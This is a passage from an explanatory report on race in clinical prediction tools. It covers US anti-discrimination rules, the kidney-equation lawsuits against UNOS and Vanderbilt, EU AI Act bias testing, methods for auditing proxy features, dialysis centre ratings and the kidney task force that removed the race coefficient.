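Under American discrimination law, accuracy is not in itself a defence of race-based prediction, although defenders of the practice appeal to it. Disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, means treating a patient worse because of race. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral puts one racial group at a disadvantage, whatever its purpose. A race coefficient raises a disparate treatment problem because race is one of the model's inputs, while a race-blind model with unequal results raises a disparate impact problem. In 2025 and 2026 the federal government largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact, while Black kidney patients were suing over the deliberate use of race.

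### The rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule's online text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), defines these as any tool, "automated or non-automated", that supports clinical decisions, which includes formulas on printed cards as well as neural networks.

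The rule applies to HHS, the insurance exchanges created under the Act, and anyone who receives federal assistance for a health programme. Payments from Medicare, the public insurance for older people, now count as federal assistance, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), so the rule applies to most hospitals and doctors. It does not apply to a company that sells them a tool unless that company also receives federal assistance.

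45 CFR 92.210, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids discrimination through the use of any such tool. It also creates an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected trait, and a duty to make reasonable efforts "to mitigate the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use" for each tool identified. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the two duties on 1 May 2025.

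The rule does not define "reasonable efforts". In the preamble, HHS listed factors its investigators might consider, including the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A large teaching hospital would therefore have to do more than a small rural practice. Neither would have to stop using a tool merely because race is an input. Mitigation could mean replacing the tool, checking its results by group, or telling doctors when to disregard it.

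The two duties probably cover more tools than HHS's concern with race would suggest, because almost every clinical equation uses age or sex. Read literally, they would apply to the care-management algorithm that predicted cost, which used age and sex but not race. The third part refers to discrimination in general, so a hospital using that algorithm would also have to consider racial bias. An investigator might read the rule more narrowly and look only for discrimination by the trait the tool uses. An X-ray model that takes only pixels seems to fall outside both duties, even if it can detect race. The general ban still applies to it, but unintended unequal results would violate the ban only if "discriminate" includes them.

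Section 92.210 was still in force after the main legal challenge to the 2024 rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed the affected provisions in its notice of the ruling in the Federal Register (2026). Section 92.210 is not among them, and HHS confirmed that the rest of the rule remains in force. The two sets of federal cuts later in 2026 changed other regulations.

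### Cuts to the surrounding rules

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's Title VI regulations used to forbid methods with a discriminatory purpose or effect. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced a final rule, effective immediately, that ended liability for effects alone. The Justice Department had made the same change to its own regulations in a rule published in the Federal Register in December 2025. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance their numbers by race. It will still consider statistical disparities as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination.

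The Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals, including patients, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. Now that the agencies are withdrawing from enforcement, LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* concludes that people with such claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

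LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, also notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The text of the Section 1557 rule is therefore unchanged. But Section 1557 borrows its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and the same HHS office enforces both. That office's director, Paula Stannard, has promised not to pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The office now seems unlikely to pursue a hospital over a race-blind tool with unequal results.

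The cost algorithm is harder to challenge than the kidney equation because a Title VI claim now requires proof of intent. State law may still offer a remedy, since the Section 1557 rule leaves stronger state protections intact. New York's regulators challenged the cost algorithm in 2019.

The other cut concerns information about the tools. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and an HHS agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the certification requirements. From January 2025, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives examples, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it learned from, and how well it performed.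 Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

ONC proposed removing these requirements in HTI-5, a package of cuts. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC argued that the disclosures had no demonstrated clinical utility and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Nonalgorithmic reports that the final rule of October 2026 removed the 31 disclosures and the risk management requirements. The rule removed only 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication, which is 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

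Such disclosures were useful to the staff who choose and check a hospital's software, even if ONC is right that few doctors read them. A hospital still has to identify tools that use race, and it will soon have to persuade developers to volunteer information they used to be required to give.

### Three suits over waiting time

The lawsuits over the kidney equation allege intentional discrimination, so the retreat from disparate impact does not directly affect them. All of them are against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit contractor that managed the national transplant list. The patients claim that the race coefficient delayed the start of their waiting time and so deprived them of kidneys.

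*Randall* is a proposed class action in Los Angeles against UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai medical centre. It alleges discrimination under Title VI, unfair competition, and breach of the duty that doctors owe their patients. In 2024 the court rejected UNOS's argument that Randall had sued too late, reasoning that someone on a waiting list expects delay and has no reason to suspect wrongdoing. It also let Randall proceed with the claim that Cedars-Sinai was responsible for its doctors' failure to disclose the coefficient.

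In February 2026 Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong considered whether the case could go forward as a class action. Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that she reserved her decision and denied long-standing joint motions by the defendants. Certification would allow one case to settle questions common to thousands of patients. The coefficient would be easier to address for the whole class than the harm, because it multiplied every Black patient's estimate by the same number, while patients lost different amounts of time and some would not have received a kidney sooner without it.

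In *Holt*, a Black military veteran sued UNOS and several university medical schools in federal court in Georgia. In April 2025, UNOS asked the court to dismiss the suit (Law360, *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*). The judge refused, and the Title VI claim can proceed (Caulder, February 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*).

A third case, *Welch*, has already tested similar claims against evidence. Dexter Welch, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, began dialysis in April 2018, and his waiting time ran from that date. In late 2023 Vanderbilt found a blood result from September 2011 that gave an eGFR of 23 with the race coefficient and 19 without it. The corrections policy then added the 2,417 days between the blood test and dialysis to his waiting time, which was worth 6.62 points in the ranking for kidneys at 1/365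 of a point per day. But Vanderbilt had made him inactive on the list in October 2022 because of poor health, so he could no longer receive a kidney.

FindLaw reproduces the opinion in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, which Midpage dates to 19 February 2025. The opinion came at summary judgment, the stage when a judge decides which claims have enough evidence to go to a jury.

### Whether UNOS is covered, and who chose the equation

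UNOS defeated Welch's Title VI claim without having to defend the coefficient. Title VI applies only to programmes that receive federal financial assistance. The judge held that "assistance" means a subsidy, and that the government was paying UNOS for a service. An organisation can therefore run a national system under a federal contract and not be covered by the main federal law against racial discrimination in funded programmes.

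The Georgia ruling does not necessarily contradict this. Courts deciding whether to dismiss a suit generally assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The Tennessee judge also refused to dismiss the Title VI claim at that stage, because Welch had alleged a subsidy and UNOS had not supplied its contract. The judge ruled for UNOS only after reading the contract. *Holt* could still end the same way, although a court in Georgia is free to interpret the law differently.

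UNOS also denies responsibility for the equation. In September 2026, it argued in a proposed class action that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. The policy quoted in *Welch* partly supports this, since it sets a threshold of 20 and names no formula. Patients say the policy allowed and encouraged the race-based version. The network's 2022 ban also shows that it could forbid race-based estimates.

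### Intent and causation at the hospital

Vanderbilt did not dispute that it received federal assistance. It argued that using the coefficient was not evidence of intent to discriminate, because equations that included race were the national standard of care. It also pointed out that its laboratory reports showed both values for every patient, and that it followed the same steps for listing all patients.

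The judge decided that a jury should hear the claim. The judge reasoned that the case involved more than disparate impact, since Vanderbilt had applied a multiplier to Welch's result solely because of his race. The law requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show deliberate indifference, meaning that the defendant knew of discrimination and responded unreasonably.

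Some of the evidence came from Vanderbilt's own decision to stop using the race-based value. In July 2020, two years before the national ban, a senior executive told staff that the hospital would drop it as part of an effort to remove "sources of racism in our environment". The judge treated this as an admission. Staff also drafted a message telling patients that their kidney numbers might change, but didn't mention race, partly to avoid causing mistrust. Welch didn't learn of the race-based value until December 2023.

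This evidence is stronger for the later years than the earlier ones. The blood test was in 2011, when the race coefficient was standard, and the internal doubts date from about 2019. By July 2020, Vanderbilt knew enough to stop reporting the value, but it did not promptly correct the record of a patient still waiting for a kidney.

The opinion describes the muscle-mass theory as debunked. The statistical evidence for the coefficient was stronger, and Vanderbilt could use it to argue that it meant to measure kidney function accurately. That might persuade a jury that Vanderbilt did not intend harm, but the equation still treated Welch differently because of his race.

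Welch also has to prove that he would have had a better chance of a kidney without the coefficient. His expert, David Cutler, examined 307 occasions when the system matched a donated kidney with possible recipients. Cutler concluded that with the extra waiting time, Welch would certainly have received at least two offers between 2019 and 2022 for kidneys that Vanderbilt had provisionally been willing to accept, and might have received others. Vanderbilt replied that listing and transplantation depend on many medical judgements. The judge left that dispute to the jury too, but rejected Welch's claims for punitive damages and for breach of the hospital's duty as his carer.

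### The case against race-conscious correction

Opponents of equity programmes invoke the same laws as the kidney patients. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by current White House aide Stephen Miller, petitioned the government to repeal part of the Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model. This six-year federal programme requires 103 hospitals to take part and pays or charges them based on their kidney transplant performance. Fox News reports that the petition relied on Title VI, Section 1557 and the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, among other grounds.

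The group objected to "health equity plans", in which hospitals would identify disparities, set goals for reducing them and measure progress. The plans were voluntary, and HHS had dropped an earlier proposal to adjust hospitals' scores for equity. But the group argued that the government still encouraged hospitals to consider race in transplant decisions by including the plans in a compulsory programme. Because there are too few kidneys for everyone, a hospital that favours one patient by race disadvantages another, who may have had no part in any past injustice.

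That objection is strong against choosing recipients by race but weaker against the plans, because a hospital could reduce a gap by finding kidney disease earlier or helping patients complete the tests needed to join the waiting list. The plans also left the national ranking of candidates unchanged. A final rule in June 2026 nevertheless removed the plans, effective 1 July. The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden’s Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026) quotes the rule's statement that transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". The article overstates what the voluntary plans did when it describes the old policy as requiring hospitals to consider race in allocating organs.

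The group's reasoning could also apply to the waiting-time corrections, which are open only to Black candidates and can move other people down the list. The corrections are easier to defend than a general preference because each one reverses a racial adjustment to a specific person's test result. The network could strengthen the defence by offering a correction to anyone whose listing was delayed by a race-adjusted estimate, whatever their recorded race. This would cover nearly the same people, and would also help those of mixed background whose records list different races.

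Federal rules now differ on such remedies. The July 2026 rule deleted Title VI provisions that required organisations to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination, or that allowed them to give special consideration to race when a group was poorly served. The Section 1557 rule still lets HHS order remedies for past discrimination, including for people who would have been in a programme if the discrimination had not occurred. It also permits voluntary steps to overcome unequal participation if they are "nondiscriminatory", but whether such remedies meet that condition is in dispute.

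### What a hospital can do with an audit

A hospital needs to record race to check whether a tool works equally well for Black and White patients. None of these federal rules forbids recording it, but legal difficulties arise when the check finds a difference.

Suppose a hospital's audit finds that an X-ray model misses more disease in Black patients. If the hospital ignores the finding, a patient could later cite the audit as evidence of deliberate indifference, as Welch cited Vanderbilt's internal discussions. If it lowers the decision threshold for Black patients, it has in effect added a race coefficient, and a patient of another race could allege intentional discrimination. A hospital that never runs the audit creates no such evidence but may fail in its duty under Section 1557, and its model will keep missing disease.

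Repairs that apply the same rule to every patient are legally safer. A hospital can measure cystatin C, set thresholds by X-ray view, or have a model predict illness instead of cost. It may use race to find the problem and check the repair, but no patient's result depends on race. Such a repair is not always available. For example, leaving race out of the colorectal cancer model worsened its calibration for minority patients, and a hospital without a better predictor would have to weigh that loss against the legal risk of using race. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders criteria for when to keep race as a variable.

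### Bias testing under the EU AI Act

European developers face an earlier obstacle, because EU data protection law forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Many European hospitals therefore lack the records an American hospital would use for an audit. The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates a narrow exception for high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need outside certification.

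Article 10 of the Act requires developers of such systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They may use sensitive data for this only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This exception permits testing and correction but does not settle whether the finished model may take race as an input.

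The Act puts this duty on developers, whereas the Section 1557 rule puts its duties on hospitals, which usually know less about how a model was built. The American duties already apply, but the European ones were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for certain listed uses, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

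## How an evaluator can judge a proxy

The Section 1557 rule requires American hospitals to look for tools that use race and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it includes no method for deciding whether a particular use is acceptable. People who object to a model's reasoning may be making any of five claims: the model will fail in other settings, it reflects past treatment or neglect, the category is badly measured, a more direct measurement exists, or using the feature wrongs the patient even if it predicts well. An evaluator can test the first four claims, but the fifth also requires a value judgement.

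The evaluator first has to find out whether the model relies on the feature. If the model is an equation, the coefficient shows this. For image and language models, the evaluator has to run erasure experiments or test whether changing the patient's stated race changes the output.

### Objections that evidence can test

To find out whether a model will fail elsewhere, an evaluator applies it unchanged to patients from other hospitals and later years, and checks its calibration in each racial group. A proxy may well pass these tests. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* that valid prediction requires only that an association stay stable across similar populations, whatever its cause. The new setting therefore has to differ in ways that could change the association. For example, race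 may predict lung disease equally well in ten cities where Black residents breathe dirtier air, but those results would be a poor guide to a city where they do not.

Were and colleagues recommend a silent trial, in which a hospital runs the model on its own patients without showing staff the results. Because the predictions can't influence care, they can't become self-fulfilling, as a low score for vaginal birth might. But the trial can't reveal harm that begins when doctors act on the predictions, such as by sending home pneumonia patients who have asthma, so the hospital still has to monitor the model once staff start using it.

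To detect whether a model reflects past treatment or neglect, an evaluator needs a second measure of health that depends less on what doctors did, such as the blood tests that revealed the problem with the care-management algorithm. Testing the model on more records of the same kind will not reveal the problem, because the new records contain the same pattern. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* warns that including race variables can make a model's weights reflect unequal access to diagnostic tests. It raises a similar concern about family history, since recent immigrants and people without documented family records appear to have fewer risk factors. Manski had used family history as an uncontroversial comparison for race, but it can also reflect past access to care.

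Ladin and colleagues show how to check the direction of a proxy's errors. Missed diagnoses make the recorded risk of diabetes in underserved groups too low, but Black and Asian Americans still have a higher recorded risk than White Americans. Missed diagnoses therefore probably did not create the difference, though they may have hidden part of it.

If the complaint is that race is badly measured, the evaluator can compare recorded race with how patients identify themselves, then recalculate the predictions for everyone whose record was wrong. Ladin and colleagues describe self-report as the usual gold standard, and want developers and hospitals to define race in the same way. Recording errors also make the proxy less informative for patients whose race was recorded correctly. In the two-group example at the start, group A had an 11% risk of disease and group B had 8%. If clerks recorded 10%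 of each group as belonging to the other, the risks calculated from the records would be 10.7% and 8.3%.

Once someone has collected a more direct measurement than race, an evaluator can easily test it by adding it to the model and checking whether race still changes any decisions. Cystatin C did well on a test of this kind, while body proportions gave mixed results for lung function. Were and colleagues advise always asking whether data on social and economic conditions could supplement or replace race. They also recommend analyses within racial groups, and a postcode's deprivation score would have to pass that test.

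### Whether using race wrongs the patient

A model might pass all these tests and still give a patient grounds for complaint. Khor and colleagues found that their cancer model was less well calibrated for minority patients when it left out race, but they acknowledge the concern about judging an individual's risk by the average of a racial group. Ladin and colleagues describe a principle behind this concern, anticlassification, which holds that decisions should not depend on a person's racial category.

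Defenders of using race in a model can reply that every prediction judges a person by the average of some group, such as 60-year-olds or people with high blood pressure. Critics can fairly answer that everyone who lives long enough passes through each age, whereas a racial rule applies to the same people all their lives, and that doctors have long used race to justify worse care. But defenders can also appeal to antisubordination, the rival principle that rules should not leave a disadvantaged group worse off. This principle may require using race if a race-free model underestimates Black patients' risk.

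Evidence can show how many patients would get better advice if the model used race, how much they would gain, and whether patients mind, but not how much better a prediction must be to justify classifying someone by race. Some people think no improvement could be enough. The question is much easier when the benefit is tiny. In diabetes screening, for example, race changed few decisions and added almost nothing to the total benefit, so an evaluator could leave it out without deciding whether a larger improvement would justify using it.

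### What published guidance requires

After its 2023 meeting, the Council of Medical Specialty Societies said it was an open question what evaluators should ask when assessing an algorithm and which analyses they should include. Later guidance answers parts of that question.

GUIDE, a set of 31 statements that at least three-quarters of a 14-member expert panel supported, has the most specific criteria for keeping race as a variable. When a prediction helps a patient choose between options, such as whether to have a prostate biopsy, the patient wants the most accurate estimate. Developers may include race in such a prediction only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other facts they could obtain, and large enough to change some patients' decisions. When a prediction is used to ration something scarce, such as organs for transplant, patients want a high priority, and the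 main test is whether including race reduces disparities. The panel took this distinction from a framework in Paulus and Kent's *Predictably unequal* (2020).

Ladin and colleagues illustrate the rationing case with a diabetes model developed from the records of over a million Americans with prediabetes. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to people with a predicted risk above about 10%, Black patients would make up 31% of those selected without race in the model and 51% with it. Including race also brought Black patients' predicted risk into line with their actual outcomes, which is stronger evidence for including it than their larger share of the people selected.

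The criteria leave a lot to judgement. The panel set no minimum size for a meaningful effect and gave no method for weighing accuracy against the harms of using race. It is also unclear which facts count as obtainable. In England, a cystatin C test costs about nine times as much as a creatinine test, so hospitals might disagree about whether it is obtainable. Ladin and colleagues accept that race-free prediction may often be preferable even where race improves accuracy, because the clinical benefit can be modest.

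*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a general standard for prediction models, sets out what researchers should report about a model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), another general standard, helps readers decide whether to believe the results. It has 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how researchers tested it, covering the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. According to *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models in patients with sepsis-associated acute kidney injury*, a review that used the tool, PROBAST+AI includes new criteria on algorithmic bias and on how well the data represent patients. One unfavourable answer is enough to rate that whole part of the study at high risk of bias.

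These questions should help an evaluator spot unrepresentative data or a badly defined outcome, but they are less helpful with a proxy feature. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* summarises the checks on predictors, which cover how developers defined and prepared each input and whether doctors will have it when they use the model. An accurately recorded race variable could pass these checks. In *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023) developed an addition to such tools that deals specifically with racial equity. Studies often give evaluators little to appraise, however. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision support reported any analysis of equity.

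Were and colleagues (2025) look more directly at how a model reaches its predictions. Their framework lists points to consider at six stages, from the model's purpose to its deployment. These include what race represents in the model, why results differ between groups, and whether the model detects race from other inputs and uses it as a shortcut. They also call for independent audits before deployment. They had not tried the framework on real cases when they published it, and they leave the people involved to agree on a trade-off when accuracy and fairness conflict.

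Runquist, writing in November 2026 for hospital leaders who buy AI tools, adds a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses. These clauses may become more important once the federal disclosure requirements for developers end in late December. Runquist notes that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients, so the advice has less support for other groups.

### An audit at the treatment threshold

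*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, the spread of predictions among patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. Net benefit subtracts the harm of unnecessary treatment from the benefit of treating true cases:

net benefit = cases treated − others treated × t / (1 − t)

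Here t is the decision threshold. Researchers usually divide the result by the number of patients.

The two-group example shows why an audit needs this measure. At its 10% threshold, doctors using the model with neither input (AUC 0.50) treat nobody. Those using the group-only model (AUC 0.54) treat all 1,000 people in group A, including 110 of the 190 future cases. Those using the exposure model (AUC 0.68) treat 600 people, including 120 future cases.

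Removing the group label lowers the AUC by only 0.04, but at the 10% threshold it ends treatment for all 1,000 people, including the 110 cases. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would think the removal had very little effect. The table gives the net benefit at this threshold and three others.

| Threshold | Neither input | Group only | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 54 | 54 | 84 |
| 9% | 11 | 22 | 73 |
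| 10% | 0 | 11 | 67 |
| 12% | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Removing the label changes who gets treated only when the threshold lies between the two groups' risks of 8% and 11%. At a 7% threshold, doctors treat everyone whether or not the model uses the label, and at 12% they treat no one. The AUCs are the same in every row. Measuring the exposure is better at all four thresholds, so critics who want the label removed and defenders who fear the loss of accuracy could both support replacing the label with the measured exposure.

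At the 10% threshold, replacing the label with the exposure ends treatment for 600 people in A and starts it for 200 in B. A's net benefit rises from 11 to 44, because sparing 570 people an unnecessary treatment outweighs missing 30 who will develop the disease. An auditor who counted only the missed cases in A would report a harm. B's net benefit rises from 0 to 22. The total gain is equivalent to treating about 56 more cases, so measuring the exposure in 2,000 people is worthwhile if testing 36 people costs less than the benefit of treating one case.

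Real replacements are rarely perfect. Suppose the only available test detects 70% of exposed people and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If doctors treat everyone who tests positive, they will treat 840 people, including 105 cases. The net benefit is 23, still twice that of the group label. Among people who test positive, the risk is 14% in A and 10.5% in B, so the label still helps predict risk. But both figures are above the 10% treatment threshold, and everyone who tests negative has a risk below it, so adding the label would change no decisions. The label would therefore fail GUIDE's criterion at this threshold, although it would pass at 12%.

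The auditor should also test conditions that the data don't include. If exposure in A fell to the level in B, doctors using the group-only model would still treat everyone in A. The net benefit would be −22, which is worse than treating nobody. With the exposure model, the net benefit would be 44.

An evaluator can find another warning sign by looking at results within each group. The group-only model is calibrated in both A and B, but its AUC within each is 0.50 because it gives everyone in a group the same score. The exposure model's AUC is 0.68 within A and 0.66 within B. Ladin and colleagues recommend comparing groups by AUC and calibration because error rates at a threshold depend on how common the outcome is. In their simulation, a model whose risk estimates were exactly right caught 42% of cases in a low-risk group and 78% in a high-risk one.

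### Ranking dialysis centres

Race can play a different role in a formula that rates clinics. Medicare publishes a mortality rating for each dialysis centre, based on the ratio of actual deaths to expected deaths among similar patients. The formula for expected deaths has included patients' race and ethnicity as well as their age and illnesses.

In *Risk Adjustment and the Assessment of Disparities in Dialysis Mortality Outcomes*, Kalbfleisch, Wolfe and colleagues note that Black patients on dialysis tend to live longer than other dialysis patients, for reasons that are not entirely clear. A centre with many Black patients should therefore have fewer deaths than average, and a formula that predicts deaths without using race can make it look good even if its care is poor. They examined 5,920 centres in 2010. The 10% of centres with the highest share of Black patients had 7% fewer deaths than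 predicted when the formula left out race, and 6% more than predicted when it included race.

Adjusting for race carelessly could have hidden poor care. If bad centres treat a large share of Black patients, comparing all Black patients with everyone else confuses the effect of race with the effect of the centre. Kalbfleisch and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of race by comparing patients within the same centre. With that adjustment, death rates for both Black and other patients tended to be further above expectation at centres with more Black patients, which suggests a problem with the centres or their surroundings. But if Black patients received worse care at every centre, the formula, like the heart surgery models, would still count the resulting deaths as expected.

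In July 2025, Medicare officials stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation of the possible effect on dialysis centres' ratings. Using data from 2017 to 2020, researchers rated 6,895 centres twice, once with race and ethnicity in the formula and once without. Without them, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, as did nearly 22% of those with the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients got worse ratings.

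The gap in ratings between centres with more and fewer disadvantaged patients almost disappeared, although the care was the same. Someone who wanted equal ratings might welcome this, but a doctor choosing where to refer a patient could wrongly conclude that a centre had improved. These figures are projections, since it is not yet clear how Medicare will calculate future ratings.

Some dialysis centres get worse ratings for helping patients towards a transplant when the formula includes race, and this may not be entirely their fault. *Promoting Transplant Access Through Dialysis Facility Performance Metrics* discusses whether differences in such ratings reflect patients' social circumstances, which would justify further adjustment, or the quality of care, which patients need to know about. Kalbfleisch and colleagues found that adjusting for the socioeconomic status of patients' postcodes had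 a negligible effect on their results for race. But a postcode is a crude measure of poverty, so this finding does not settle the question.

The usual objections to using race in diagnosis are weaker when race is used to rate centres that treat kidney failure. Recording one patient's race wrongly hardly changes a centre's ratio, and no patient's test result depends on race. Omitting race may also hide poor care at centres that many Black patients use. An evaluator could therefore reject race in the equation for kidney function and still want it in these ratings.

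### Accept, disclose, replace, restrict or reject

An evaluator can accept a proxy feature if it improves decisions in independent data, no practical substitute exists, and the objection in principle to using it is weak. The dialysis adjustment comes close to meeting these conditions. Because exposures and treatments change, the evaluator should also set a date to recheck the feature.

Another option is to keep the feature but disclose it. GUIDE recommends that clinicians or health systems tell patients when a model uses race. Disclosure is most useful when patients have a real choice, because those who object can ask for an estimate without race. It helps less when a score determines someone's place in a queue. Disclosure to doctors alone is not enough. Vanderbilt's laboratory reports showed both kidney values, but Dexter Welch did not learn of the race-based one until 12 years after his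 blood test.

If a better input or target exists, the evaluator can recommend replacing the proxy, provided the new model passes the same audit. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies reports that the federal review found that no single method of reducing racial bias worked best for every algorithm, so developers can't assume that a fix that worked in one field will work in another. Hospitals also need to decide what to use until the replacement is ready.

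Restricting a model means allowing it only for the uses and populations in which it works. Caruana thought the unedited pneumonia model suitable for insurers but not for treatment decisions, and a clinic could use the caesarean calculator to inform a conversation but not as a cutoff. Restrictions are hard to enforce because anyone who has a score can use it for another purpose.

An evaluator should reject a feature that does not improve decisions, such as the race item in the STONE score, which did not predict kidney stones in a later study. An evaluator can also reasonably reject a feature that does improve decisions, if they think the wrong to patients outweighs the gain. They should then publish an estimate of how many patients will get worse advice without the feature, so that people who weigh the two differently can challenge the decision.

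## Who decides which features are acceptable

An evaluator can recommend keeping or rejecting a proxy, but someone else usually makes the decision. Committees of medical specialists have made most of the decisions about race in clinical equations, often under pressure from students, hospitals and city officials. These committees have reached different conclusions on similar questions, and patients have had little part in the debate. Surveys suggest that the public is more willing to accept race in a calculator than the medical societies that removed it were.

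### Students and petitions

Medical students objected to the kidney equation's race coefficient before any national body reviewed it. Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?* describes how Naomi Nkinsi, a student at the University of Washington, asked her classmates whether a White donor's kidney would become Black inside her. Her university dropped the coefficient in June 2020. A petition against it at Mount Sinai in New York had more than 1,600 signatures by midsummer, and the hospital dropped the coefficient that December.

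The campaign may also have affected research funding. In 2019 the National Institutes of Health rejected a proposal from Lesley Inker's group at Tufts to estimate kidney function in other populations and with substances other than creatinine. The group's second application put more emphasis on the problem of race, and in December 2020 it received $800,000. Inker points out that first applications often fail, so the timing may be a coincidence.

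Local changes could cause new problems. Titus (2021), in *CAP Today*, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, describes how a few faculty members and trainees at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital persuaded the laboratory to report two values labelled "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass" instead of by race. Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, complained that they had done this without others knowing and that the labels "stereotyped ethnic groups even more". Hospitals were also choosing different fixes, so the same blood sample could give different results at different hospitals. Chi-yuan Hsu, who had tested the muscle explanation, told Undark that activists should raise awareness and the establishment should "come up with a better way".

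### The kidney task force

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force, co-chaired by Powe and Cynthia Delgado. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues (2021) describe how it worked in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*. It had 14 unpaid members, mostly kidney specialists. The organisations' leaders chose the co-chairs and the first members, and the co-chairs then asked for patients and for experts in drug dosing and public health to be added. Members declared their leanings at the first meeting and agreed to keep their discussions confidential, including by staying off social media.

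The two patient members, Glenda Roberts and Curtis Warfield, had both received kidney transplants. In Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021), Warfield says their task was to explain what patients understood about the calculation and how it felt to have separate results for African Americans and everyone else. They also helped write the task force's statements. The task force met over 40 times, according to Titus, and heard from 97 experts and about 450 others, including students, health workers, patients and relatives.

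Its interim report contains 30 numbered statements and labels each claim as evidence or value. This is a good idea, though the labels are not always right. For example, a prediction that cystatin C tests could become cheaper is labeled a value. The labels make one inconsistency easy to see. The members agreed, as a value, that an equation should not be more biased or less accurate for any racial group. They also agreed, as evidence, that the existing race-based equations performed equally well for Black patients and others. Together these statements support keeping the race coefficient.

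The task force nevertheless recommended the 2021 race-free equation, which in CKD-EPI's tests more than doubled the gap between the groups' typical errors. Inker, a member of the task force, told Titus that the equation's main advantage was that it did not disproportionately affect any one group. The errors were about the same size for both groups, which supports that claim, but the estimates were too low for Black participants and too high for others, which makes it hard to defend if the direction of the error also matters. The task force must have based its decision partly on another value, and the interim report had already called the use of race in medicine "potentially problematic".

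Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, attacks the decision on this point. He argues that the old equation gave Black and non-Black patients the same treatment recommendations when their measured kidney function was the same. In effect, he is asking for separation. He also says that the new equation removes a kidney disease diagnosis from 5.51 million non-Black adults, compared with the 3.1 million that CKD-EPI projected.

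### The options it rejected

The task force listed 26 ways to estimate kidney function. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* gives the six criteria it used to compare them:

- whether laboratories had a standardised test available
- how easily they could adopt the method
- how diverse the population behind the equation was
- how well it matched measured kidney function
- what it would do to care, research and the tracking of disease
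- how well it served patients

Some of the options kept race but hid it, as the San Francisco labels did. Others gave everyone the value for Black patients, or used one coefficient weighted by the share of African Americans in the population. With a simple weighted average, the estimate for the 55-year-old man, which was 18.5 without the coefficient, would have been about 18.9 in a population that was 13% Black and 20.0 in one that was half Black. His place on a transplant list could then have depended on the racial makeup of the local population.

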